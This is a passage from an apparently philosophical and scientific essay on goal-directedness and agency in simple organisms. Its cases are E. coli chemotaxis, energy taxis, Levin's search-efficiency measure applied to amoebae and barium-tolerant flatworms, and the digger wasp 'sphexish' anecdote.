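The cell has six to eight flagella, long stiff filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot, so its next run starts in a roughly random direction. A run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. At speeds between 20 and 60 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second,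 the average run covers 35 micrometres, and in thin liquid the average change of direction is 68 degrees. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces a track from 1972 in which a normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds. A mutant that could not respond to chemicals swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run.

Nothing in the cell selects the new direction after a tumble. The cell affects its course only by changing how long it swims before tumbling again. It swims for longer if the concentration of an attractant is higher than it was a few seconds ago, and tumbles sooner if the concentration has fallen.

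A small bias in the length of its runs is enough to move a cell towards the source. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second in a narrow tube, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the source but only 1 second away from it. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. It therefore drifts towards the source at 4 micrometres per second, even though half its runs go the wrong way.

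*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Hazelbauer, 2012) describes the chemistry. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme, CheA, which supplies phosphate groups to a protein called CheY. With phosphate attached, CheY binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps running. Another protein, CheZ, helps remove the phosphate, so old signals soon fade.

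With these parts alone, a cell surrounded by attractant would rarely tumble, whichever way it was going. Methylation of the receptors provides the memory it needs. After attractant binds, the enzyme CheR attaches more methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, which makes CheA active again. When attractant becomes scarcer, the enzyme CheB removes some of them. Attractant acts on CheA quickly, but methylation lags by about four seconds, so the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago. CheA's activity therefore reflects the difference between that concentration and the current one. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* notes that once the concentration levels off, tumbling returns to its usual rate, however high the concentration.

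Unlike the simple homing torpedo, which could not detect whether its turns were helping, the bacterium detects whether its surroundings are improving. If an experimenter moves the source behind the cell during a run, swimming on lowers the concentration around it, and the cell soon tumbles and swims in other directions. It therefore passes a reversed-effect test for direction. Its random tumbles may also take it round a small barrier, which James's filings never get past.

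However, the cell can't revise the rule. If someone altered the motors so that CheY with phosphate made them turn counterclockwise, an attractant would cause more tumbling. Runs towards the source would become shorter than runs away from it, and the cell would drift away. Its memory would still register that conditions were getting worse, but the cell would keep responding the wrong way.

### Attraction without nourishment

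When the biochemist Julius Adler began studying the behaviour of *E. coli* at the University of Wisconsin in 1960, a common view was that bacteria respond to the benefit they get from a chemical, so that a cell approaches sugar because using the sugar changes how it swims. Adler published a test of this view in *Science* in 1969.

Adler's laboratory adapted a method that the German botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer had used in the 1880s. The experimenter fills a fine glass tube with a chemical solution and places it in liquid containing bacteria. The chemical diffuses out, creating a gradient, and the experimenter measures how many bacteria gather in the tube. Pfeffer had judged the number under a microscope, whereas Adler's research assistant, Marge Dahl, spread the tube's contents on plates where the bacteria could grow.

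*E. coli* can normally metabolise the sugar galactose, breaking it down for energy and materials. The bacteria also swam towards close chemical relatives of galactose that they couldn't metabolise. Mutants that could not metabolise an attractant, or even accumulate it inside the cell, were still attracted to it. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) lists further results from the same work. Some chemicals that the bacteria used extensively failed to attract them, and some mutants could metabolise a chemical but no longer swam towards it. Attraction also persisted when the liquid already contained something else that the cells could use. Adler inferred from these results that extensive use of a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for cells to be attracted to it.

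Attractants interfered with one another only if they had similar structures, as one would expect if similar molecules were competing for the same receptor. This suggests that the cells were responding to the binding of attractants to receptors.

The experiments amount to a changed-value test. Swimming up the gradient still brought the mutants to a higher concentration of galactose, but the galactose was worthless to them. An animal that goes somewhere for food should stop going once it has had a chance to find out that there is none. The mutants never get anything from galactose, yet they keep swimming towards it. The normal cells that swam towards an attractant with other food all around them resemble a cat that hunts just as keenly after a large dinner. In the cat's case, this was evidence against a meal being the goal.

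One might object that people drink diet cola purposefully, for the taste, though it gives them almost no energy. The bacterium's end might likewise be a rising concentration of galactose, whatever that leads to. This describes its behaviour better than "food" does, and it fits the way the cell abandons a direction that has stopped working. But if the cola made a person ill several times, they would probably stop wanting it. Adler's cells had no comparable way to lose their attraction to galactose, because the receptors respond to its structure and nothing he found made that response depend on what the sugar did for the cell.

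### When the cell responds to its own energy

Adler's conclusion was too general. Egbert and colleagues review evidence of energy taxis, in which a bacterium's movements depend on how well it is producing energy. The signal usually comes from the electron transport system, a series of molecules that pass electrons along, releasing energy the cell can use. Changes in this system can affect CheA and, through it, the motors.

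Adler gave glycerol as an example of a chemical that *E. coli* uses but doesn't swim towards, but the microbiologist Igor Zhulin and his collaborators later observed *E. coli* swimming towards it at similar concentrations. There is also evidence that *E. coli*'s attraction to proline and succinate depends on metabolism. The cells swim towards oxygen only if they can carry out the chemical reaction that uses it.

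The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* seems to find food mainly by energy taxis, and the results are almost the reverse of Adler's. Egbert and colleagues report that chemical relatives of an attractant have no effect if the cell can't metabolise them. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant abolishes the response to that chemical only. If another usable chemical is present, the cells ignore every attractant tested. Chemicals that support growth better also attract the cells more strongly.

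*Azospirillum* therefore passes the changed-value test that *E. coli* fails with galactose, and it even loses its attraction to a chemical when it has something else to live on. The galactose result stands, since the mutants still swam towards a sugar they could not use. But no single verdict covers all bacteria, or even *E. coli*, which responds to some chemicals according to their structure and to others according to whether it can use them.

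Sensitivity to value can come from a simple mechanism. Egbert and colleagues simulated a bacterium with no sensors for anything outside itself. Its chance of tumbling rises with the concentration of a substance that its own metabolism produces. The cell swims on when its metabolism is slow and tumbles more or less in place when it is fast, so it tends to stay where it is well supplied. If a chemical stops being useful, metabolism slows and the cell leaves. It does this without comparing one end with another or recording which chemicals were useful before.

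An experimenter might take the test a step further by finding a way to speed up electron transport in *Azospirillum* that did nothing for its growth or survival. If the bacterium swam towards whatever caused the increase, its end would be faster electron transport, just as *E. coli*'s is a high concentration of galactose. Energy production is a more reliable sign of nourishment than a molecule's structure, though not a perfect one.

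### Scores for persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness into numbers. To measure persistence, they count how many of a system's moves take it towards the goal and correct for chance:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G the number that go towards the goal, and R the proportion that would do so at random. In an open tube R is 0.5, so an aimless swimmer scores 0 and one that always moves towards the goal scores 1.

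To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and divide 1 by the slope of the best-fit line. A system that always takes the direct route has a slope of 1, and so a plasticity of 1. The more extra distance a system travels per unit of starting distance, the lower its plasticity.

Lee and McShea applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a channel with a steady gradient of attractant, noting the cells' positions every half second. For comparison, a person searched 40 times with one finger for a heat source hidden under a metal plate.

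| Who is searching | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a gradient of attractant | About 0.04 in most of the channel, with a range of 0 to 0.15 | 0.714 and 0.502, for two different goal lines |
| A person feeling for heat | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances | 0.176 |

A persistence of 0.04 means that only 52 moves in every 100 went up the gradient. The person had higher persistence, and the bacterium had higher plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They warn against ranking the two species because the tasks were so different.

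The bacterium's plasticity scores are hard to interpret. Lee and McShea chose the goal lines arbitrarily and could measure only the cells that reached a line while the camera was following them. They doubt that this distorted the slope. But if a mutant swam straight and ignored the attractant, most of its cells would never reach the line, and those that were counted would have a plasticity of 1 because they took the direct route. Some of *E. coli*'s score may therefore come from its straight runs rather than from following the gradient. Measuring such mutants in the same channel would show how much.

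Even a perfect score would not distinguish purpose from mechanism. A rock falling down a well moves towards the bottom at every moment, by the shortest path, so it would score 1 on both measures. Someone who wants to reach the bottom and climbs straight down a ladder would score the same. Both scores depend only on the path a thing takes, while the means-end test concerns the path it would take if the movement led somewhere else or the destination lost its value. Lee and McShea say that no score can settle whether a system is goal-directed. Their own experiment illustrates this, because the scores measured how well *E. coli* pursued MeAsp, an altered form of the amino acid aspartate that the bacterium can't metabolise.

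### Agents, fields and ancestors

There is now a separate dispute over whether such a cell is an agent. In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) argues that bacteria are agents although they don't think. He rejects the assumption, which he calls Cartesian, that only a thinking thing can act. That assumption forces us to treat bacteria as either automata or full-blown thinkers, but he believes they are too adaptive to be automata and too limited to be thinkers. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities an environment offers a creature, and holds that it comes in degrees.

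Adler's mutants are hard to fit to this definition. They get no nourishment from galactose, yet they respond to it exactly as normal cells do. Fulda could say that a capacity sometimes misfires, but we would still need a reason to speak of opportunities here at all. *Azospirillum*'s attractants are alike in being useful to it, much as the different ways of airing a stuffy room all let in cool air. The attractants that Adler studied have in common only that they bind to the cell's receptors, so a mechanical explanation already covers them as a group. In a later paper, *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that we should attribute agency only where it is indispensable for explanation. *E. coli*'s response to galactose does not seem to meet that condition.

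In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock argue that a goal-directed thing is guided from outside, by a larger "field" that surrounds it. For the torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship, and for the bacterium it is the gradient of food. Because the field surrounds the cell wherever the cell goes, it can redirect the cell from any starting point and after any deviation. The cell needs its internal mechanism too, but the mechanism contains no information about where the food is. An experiment on dung beetles, which steer by polarised light from the sky, shows how much can depend on a field. When experimenters fitted the beetles with small shields that hid the sky, they could no longer find their way straight out from the dung pile.

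This account explains well where the guidance comes from. It explains less about why the cell goes up the gradient and not down, since the same gradient would guide a cell with the opposite response away from the food, and a gradient of MeAsp guides *E. coli* just as well as a gradient of food would. McShea and Babcock also accept that a rock in a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree, with gravity as its field. That is consistent, but it means they never intended their notion of goal-directedness to pick out acts done for the sake of their results.

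Babcock and McShea (2024) treat agency separately in *Agency as Internal Control*, where they define it as control of a thing by fields within it. They conclude that a bacterium is more of an agent outside a food gradient than inside one, because the gradient partly controls where the cell goes. Outside the gradient, the cell is "fully agential, but it ultimately starves". They consider this a virtue of the theory, arguing that organisms do best by giving up some control to their surroundings. They also attribute some agency to hurricanes, because the large rotating winds direct the smaller eye within them.

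Babcock and McShea's own example of a person throwing dice counts against the claim about the bacterium. The thrower's movements determine how the dice land, but they say the thrower doesn't control this, because nothing inside the person can select the numbers. A tumble is much the same, since the cell's motors cause it but nothing inside the cell selects the new direction. By the same standard, a cell outside a gradient is free of outside guidance but has hardly any control over where it goes.

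Natural selection gives another sense in which the swimming is for food. Bacteria that swam towards sugars presumably ate better and left more descendants, so the swimming exists because it led to food. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* uses this explanation to argue against treating goal-directed behaviour as a sign of agency. If selection has fixed how an organism responds to each kind of stimulus, the organism causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. On this view, agency begins when selection has left the response open and the organism must weigh several goals.

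People cause their own eating even though selection shaped human hunger, so the comparison with the lawnmower proves too much. A mechanism produced by selection can still be the cause of what happens now. It is also hard to tell when a bacterium is weighing goals. Selection could have fixed how strongly a sugar and a repellent each affect tumbling, so a cell between the two might only seem to be weighing them.

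James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject the whole vocabulary in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*, in the Journal of Evolutionary Biology (2025). They mainly dispute the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither physical mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that no evidence suggests the idea could advance experimental research, and that feedback mechanisms which evolved by natural selection explain the same facts better. They recognise a different, cognitive kind of goal-directedness in humans and perhaps a few other species with complex nervous systems. They say that calling bacteria slightly cognitive to explain how minds evolved is like calling the wingless ancestors of birds slightly able to fly.

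The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that such bold claims about agency would need strong proof, but objects that DiFrisco and Gawne's target was too broad. The remark about birds, for example, does not refute Fulda's claim that bacteria are agents without cognition. For *E. coli*, though, DiFrisco and Gawne seem to be right about the word "agent", since the experimental results did not depend on whether the cell was one. Adler learned what the cells respond to by changing sugars and genes, and the later work on energy taxis corrected him by the same means.

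### What selection history explains

John Armstrong, Adler's first graduate student to work on chemotaxis, showed that selection can remove this behaviour. He placed bacteria in the middle of a plate of agar soft enough to swim through. As the cells multiplied, they ate the serine around them and then the aspartate, creating gradients that they followed outwards in rings. Armstrong took the cells that had stayed in the middle, used them to start a new plate, and repeated this many times. This produced mutants that could swim but responded to no attractant or repellent.

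On Armstrong's plates, cells left descendants by staying put, so the population changed without any cell needing to learn anything. In nature, cells that followed the gradients presumably had the advantage. This explains quite well why *E. coli* has a rule by which attractants suppress tumbling, rather than the opposite rule, which would be just as easy to describe. The rule is there because it led to food, as Wright's formula for functions requires. The same history explains why the cells are attracted to MeAsp, since a receptor that evolved to detect aspartate can also bind a very similar molecule.

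One particular run lasted three seconds because less CheY was carrying phosphate. It would have lasted just as long in a cell with the same chemistry and no ancestors, so selection history doesn't explain its length. The history also doesn't single out one end. An ancestor that reached galactose got the galactose, the energy and the better chance of dividing all together, so "it was selected for what it brought about" fits each of them.

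Above all, a history of selection doesn't show whether a cell would stop swimming towards a chemical it could no longer use. Selection presumably favoured both *E. coli*'s attraction to galactose and *Azospirillum*'s attraction to whatever it can use. Both kinds of swimming are for food in the historical sense, but only *Azospirillum* stops swimming towards a chemical when it can no longer use it. DiFrisco and Gawne could correctly call this a difference between two evolved feedback mechanisms. But it is also a difference in whether the present movement depends on the cell being able to use the chemical, and biologists found it by experimenting on living cells.

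## The amoeba and the flatworm: intelligence measured as saved search

Unlike DiFrisco and Gawne, Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks it is worth asking whether cells, tissues and even networks of genes are intelligent, and he starts from James's criterion. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Fields and Levin (2022) take as their motto "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", which they attribute to James. The line condenses what James wrote about Romeo.

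The things in James's examples moved through ordinary space. Fields and Levin extend the idea to any set of states that can be nearer to or further from one another. On their view, a developing animal moves through a space of possible body shapes, and a cell moves through a space of possible patterns of gene activity.

As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes and jaws have to move. When an experimenter scrambles the tadpole's face, these organs take new paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and the result is a largely normal frog. If each organ moved a set distance in a set direction, the frog's face would be scrambled too. In newts, several cells normally join to form a kidney tubule. When experimenters make the cells abnormally large, a tubule of the correct size forms from fewer of them. If the cells are larger still, a single cell bends round on itself and leaves a channel of the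 same diameter.

These are blocked-route tests, and the results are more impressive than the spinal frog switching feet. The tadpole's organs reach their normal places from arrangements its ancestors probably never encountered, and in the newt a single cell bends to do what several cells usually do together. But neither experiment tests whether the tissue would build something else if the usual organ became useless.

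### How much searching an organism saves

To compare such different cases, Levin and Robert Chis-Ciure of the University of Sussex proposed a single number. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), borrow the idea of a problem space from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who thought that intelligence lies in avoiding an explosion of search. A problem space specifies the states a system can be in, the moves between them and what each move costs, which moves are physically impossible, how good each state is, and how many steps ahead the system looks. The measure is then

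K = log₁₀ (cost of a random search / cost of the organism's own search).

The random searcher chooses among the possible moves without bias. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional unit means it searches ten times more efficiently.

The first example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls by pushing out bulges called pseudopods and follows a chemical, cyclic AMP, towards its source. Suppose the source is ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, away. Without a gradient to follow, the cells wander. Experimenters have measured their random-motility coefficient D, which describes how fast they spread out, at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. A wandering cell takes roughly L²/D to cover a distance L, which gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the gradient takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times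 more efficient, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Dividing by 2D instead of D, as some versions of the formula do, lowers K by only 0.3.

The comparison is sensible because the baseline comes from real amoebae with the same ability to crawl. However, K is calculated only from a distance and some times, so it doesn't depend on whether the destination is useful to the cell. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the destination as a patch of nutrients, although cyclic AMP is the signal that starving *Dictyostelium* cells release to gather together. K is the same either way, just as a bacterium swimming towards a sugar would have the same K whether or not it could use the sugar.

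### A head that tolerates barium

The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* can regrow its head. In 2019 Emmons-Bell and colleagues, working with Levin, reported keeping these worms in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks the potassium channels that cells need to control their voltage. Within 72 hours about 83 per cent of the worms had lost their heads. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated the barium. After 30 days in fresh water they had lost this tolerance, and a second dose destroyed the new heads within a day.

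The experimenters also compared gene activity in the tolerant heads with that in ordinary ones. About 2,700 transcripts (RNA copies of genes) had changed, just under 2 per cent of those they examined. Fields and Levin find this remarkable because flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, so natural selection can't have prepared them for it specifically. The worms' cells also divide too slowly to try out random changes, as a population of bacteria might, and let the survivors rebuild the head. This leaves open how the cells find the right few genes.

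Chis-Ciure and Levin modelled the worms' search, which nobody observed, by supposing that tolerance requires a change in one particular set of ten genes out of the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets. They also assume that a headless worm has 100,000 stem cells and that each tries one new set every time it divides, about every 30 hours. Trying every set would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years. The worms took 37 days, about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

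Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative, since they ignore every gene that didn't change and let all the stem cells search at once. But the result depends enormously on the number ten, which is not a measurement. The same calculation with other numbers gives:

| Genes that could be involved | Genes that must change together | Time for a random search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
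| 2,700 | 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 2,700 | 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 132 | 10 | 11 million years | 8.0 |

If two genes were enough, the worms would do hardly better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one set of genes works. If a million sets worked, K would fall by 6.

The 132 in the last row comes from *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026), which examined 12 barium-tolerant worms individually, whereas the 2019 study pooled its animals. Of 39,721 genes, 132 differed in expression from those of untreated worms. The two studies' counts aren't strictly comparable, because the later one used whole worms and a different threshold. But the earlier study didn't control for the effects of regrowing a head, so some of its 2,700 changes may have had nothing to do with barium. Untreated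 worms that had recently regrown from tail fragments differed from intact ones in the expression of 1,853 genes.

Kapsetaki and colleagues also asked whether each worm finds its own solution. Ten of the 12 worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two may have had a second pattern, but two worms are too few to be sure. Worms kept alone while they regrew their heads also ended up much like worms kept in groups of 30. If many solutions exist and each worm searches for one independently, we would expect more variety, even among clones. The results look more like a shared response that barium sets off.

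Fields and Levin had suggested that the cells may treat barium as one more case of a familiar problem, such as damage from overexcited nerves, for which they already have an evolved response. Many different causes can upset a cell's voltage, and a single set of changes might correct it whatever the cause. This would be a useful generalisation, but it would also mean that no worm ever has to search 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. A speed-dial button calls the right ten-digit number at the first attempt, while someone dialling at random would need ten billion attempts on average. The button's K is 10 because somebody has already stored the number. Likewise, a worm could have a high K because it searches well or because it inherited most of the answer. Telling these apart would require following a worm's gene activity as it adapts, but sequencing its RNA kills it.

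### A ball on the same track

A simpler case shows what else K leaves out. A walker starts at the walled end of a straight track 200 steps long. It steps forwards or backwards at random, except at the wall, where it can only step forwards. Each step adds 1, on average, to the square of its distance from the wall, so it needs an average of 200², or 40,000, steps to reach the far end. A walker that goes straight there needs 200. The ratio is 200 and K is 2.3, the same as the upper estimate for the amoeba.

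If the track is tilted, a ball will roll down it without turning back. The ball also covers the distance in 200 steps, so its K is also 2.3, but it is no more intelligent than the marble in a bowl. On a track of 2,000 steps, its K would rise to 3.3, although the ball would be doing nothing new. The longer track gives a higher score even though Chis-Ciure and Levin say that comparison with a random search automatically adjusts for the difficulty of the task.

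They could answer that the comparison is unfair. They require the random searcher to obey the same physical constraints as the system it is compared with, and they warn that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random search. A ball can't roll uphill by itself. If the rules forbid uphill steps, the random searcher also goes straight down, and the ball's K is 0. But physics and chemistry also explain why the amoeba crawls up the gradient. If the rules forbade every move that its chemistry makes unlikely, its K would fall towards 0 as well. So K depends on first deciding which causes belong to the system's policy and which to its circumstances. Counting only internal causes as policy would exclude the ball's descent, since gravity acts on it from outside. But a clockwork toy has its spring inside, and it also scores 2.3 if it runs straight along the track.

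Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as the capacity to search effectively for preferred states "despite unforeseen obstacles", but their formula leaves out the obstacles, and the amoeba in their calculation meets none. Suppose the ball and the toy have to cross a wide floor, and someone puts a barrier across most of it after they have started. Both will stop at the barrier, as James's filings stop at the card, while a random walker will eventually find the gap. If K were an average over many such arrangements, the ball and the toy would do worse than chance. Levin earlier used a similar example in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), where a dog can reach its goal behind a fence only by first moving away from the goal.

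With this addition, K would measure how well a system copes with blocked routes. A fixed rule can still get round many obstacles, as *Portia*'s does, so an experimenter would also need to reverse the effects of the system's moves, give it time to learn, and calculate K again. Chis-Ciure and Levin don't do this for either organism. Their flatworm example comes closer to such a test than their amoeba example, because barium is an unforeseen obstacle to having a working head. But the figure of 21 comes from counting combinations of genes, not from testing how the worms cope with different obstacles.

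Levin might accept that the ball has a little intelligence. He and Fields hold that their mathematical framework applies to every physical system stable enough to identify, including the earth's climate, and they expect intelligence to come in degrees. But by K, the ball is as intelligent as the amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin challenge their readers to say what they have measured, if it isn't cognition. On the track, at least, they have measured how directly something travels.

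### Cognition without neurons

Some philosophers object to the vocabulary as well as the measure. In 2018 Fred Adams argued that biologists who find "memory" or "decision-making" in cells are stretching the words. For him, cognition requires representations that are about something, can be false, and present that thing in a particular way. For example, a person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing this of the evening star, although both are Venus. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's summary in *Are plants cognitive?*, Adams thinks plants and bacteria respond to the here and now in a hardwired, inflexible way.

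Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms do have something like representations. A drug can change the pattern of voltages across a worm's body. The worm still looks normal and has one head, but if experimenters cut it, the middle piece grows two heads, and does so again after later cuts. The pattern therefore indicates the body to build after an injury, not the body the worm has now. Tissues can also misread such patterns and build the wrong structure.

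This is good evidence against the claim that tissues respond only to the here and now. It doesn't meet all of Adams's conditions, because nothing in the experiment shows that the pattern presents two heads in one way rather than another. A thermostat's dial also stores a setting that someone can change and that can differ from the room's current temperature. Sims therefore challenges the conditions themselves in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. He accepts that cognitive states must be about something, but argues that this comes in degrees and that cognitive scientists already study plenty of behaviour that doesn't involve concepts. If he is right, Adams has described only the most demanding kind of cognition.

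In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) objects to a "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions", though she does not try to show that cells lack cognition. If making a decision means combining information and acting on it, one can find decisions almost anywhere. Biologists instead identify traits across species by shared ancestry. They count a narwhal's tusk and a human canine as the same kind of tooth despite their different shapes and uses. Figdor argues that abilities also evolve together with the structures that carry them out, so anyone who attributes the same ability to a bacterium and a person needs evidence that it persisted through such large changes as the origin of many-celled bodies.

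Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that they base the constraints, costs and time limits in each problem space on measurements of the organism concerned. They add that K counts physical costs such as energy, though both of their examples measure costs in seconds. Even exact measurements wouldn't show that an amoeba and a flatworm share an ability, just as a shared score of 2.3 doesn't show that an amoeba and a ball share one. The two sides may be using the word "cognition" for different purposes. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, Figdor (2024) distinguishes human, cybernetic and evolutionary conceptions of it, and accepts that each supports a valid research programme. She had earlier placed Levin among those who apply cybernetics to living things.

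The remaining objection concerns the evidence that single cells can learn. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms, such as *E. coli* and *Paramecium*, had clear limitations and that at least some didn't replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the correction, but say that other results leave them optimistic and that no clear line separates simple learning from cognition. That may be true, but it doesn't make the experiments Loy and colleagues criticized more reliable. Their reliability matters for the reversed-effect test, which is fair only to a cell that can learn. K is unaffected, because neither example depends on showing that a cell has learned anything.

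These replies depend on a view of what it means to call something intelligent. Fields and Levin treat statements about a system's goals as engineering claims, which experimenters should judge by how well they help predict and control the system. Different observers may usefully describe the same system with different problem spaces. Chis-Ciure and Levin likewise say that such descriptions are relative to an observer and are justified only if they lead to discoveries that more conventional descriptions would not. This standard is fair but demanding. The idea that a worm solves a problem has led to interesting experiments, but no one has yet used the figure of 21 to predict anything.

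Such a prediction is possible for the barium worms. The tolerant heads in the 2019 study made more of an ion channel called TRPMα, and a drug that inhibits channels of this type removed their tolerance. An experimenter could first check that worms given only the drug can still regrow a head, then give other worms the drug and barium together from the start. If the worms have one stored response and it relies on this channel, they should fail to grow tolerant heads. If they can search for another way to the same end, some should succeed by changing the activity of a different set of genes.

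## The digger wasp that repeats its inspection

The digger wasp is famous for behaviour that looks clever until an experimenter interferes. A female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it home and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance, leaves it there and goes in to check again. In the best-known version of the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

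That version comes from *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The repetition reminded him of a computer running stored subroutines, and he argued that human intelligence could be mechanical too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted the passage repeatedly from 1973 on. The writer Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982. He coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus, *Sphex*, for behaviour that seems thoughtful but is automatic. Dennett used the word to express a worry about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

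### What the experimenters found

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced Wooldridge's anecdote to its probable source, *The Science of Life*, a popular biology book of 1931 that credits the experiment to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The same paragraph of that book also describes an American wasp that dragged her prey straight in after a few trials. Wooldridge left out both Fabre's name and the American wasp.

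Fabre's own results were mixed. *The Hunting Wasps* (Fabre, 1916), a translation of essays first published in 1879, reports forty repetitions with one yellow-winged *Sphex*. The other wasps he tried in that colony were just as persistent, and so was the next year's generation. But in another colony some distance away, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The next day, in a third place, the wasps repeated the inspection every time. Fabre decided that most of the wasps were persistent, but he gave no counts.

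Keijzer collected the later results, some of which come from wasps that hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers:

| Experimenter | Species | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | Dragged the prey straight in after 4, 4 and 7 repetitions on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions, then straight in |
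| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis*, one wasp | 15 repetitions, then seized the prey before Teschner could move it |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "Several" repetitions, then straight in |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit in all 15 trials, and 10 dragged the prey straight in |

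Jane Brockmann's study was the last that Keijzer found and the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to 15 places between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order. Besides the wasps in the table, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four repeated the visit throughout and five broke off. After the full procedure, she put the prey exactly where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always pulled it in.

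Digger wasps therefore don't normally repeat the inspection endlessly, and even the 12 persistent wasps might have changed if Brockmann had gone on past 15 trials, as Baerends's did by the twentieth trial. But breaking off doesn't show insight. If the Peckhams' wasp had learned that going in again was pointless, she should have needed fewer trials each day before breaking off, but on the last day she needed more. Her readiness to go in may instead have weakened with each visit and recovered overnight.

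### Whether another check is a mistake

Brockmann thought the wasp almost certainly has a reason to go in again, contrary to the story's premise that she has none because she has only just been inside. Prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards, so she benefits from putting it in the right position and starting again. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round. They go in head first, turn inside and come out facing the prey, ready to pull it in. They could skip the visit only if they learned to turn at the entrance. Turning can't be the whole explanation, because some *A. sabulosa* turn above ground and still repeat the visit three or four times.

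The wasp may also be looking for intruders. Fabre once saw a wasp of another genus calmly closing up a burrow that seemed to belong to a *Sphex*, with four crickets inside, while the owner ran in and out without attacking. According to the Encyclopedia of Life, females of Brockmann's species sometimes share a nest but fight if they meet inside, so it is risky to enter with a heavy load without checking first. Wasps can also respond to signs of parasites. *Ammophila dysmica* invests less in its offspring when it detects them (Rosenheim 2021, *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment in response to detection*).

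A visit takes very little time. Fabre reckoned that a yellow-winged *Sphex* has two or three days to dig and stock a burrow, usually of three cells, so losing a cell wastes most of a day's work. If a visit takes ten seconds and her working day lasts eight hours, another visit is worth making if it has more than about a 1 in 2,900 chance of saving a cell. A cricket that has moved is also a sign that something has been near the entrance. But Fabre pointed out that parasitic flies lay their eggs on prey left outside, so each visit puts the cricket at risk. Nobody has measured whether the fortieth visit does more good than harm.

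In a less famous experiment, Fabre pushed aside a Languedocian *Sphex* while she was sealing her burrow for the last time, opened it and took out the prey with her egg on it. She went in briefly, came out and carefully sealed the empty burrow. Fabre wondered whether she was saving it for later, so he waited nearly a week, and found it still closed and empty. A white-edged *Sphex* also sealed her burrow after he had stolen her locust from the entrance. This is a changed-value test, because sealing an empty burrow is useless. The wasps had a chance to find out that their burrows were empty, but sealed them anyway. Fabre describes only a case or two, but they are better evidence of rigidity than the forty inspections.

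### The smell of a leopard

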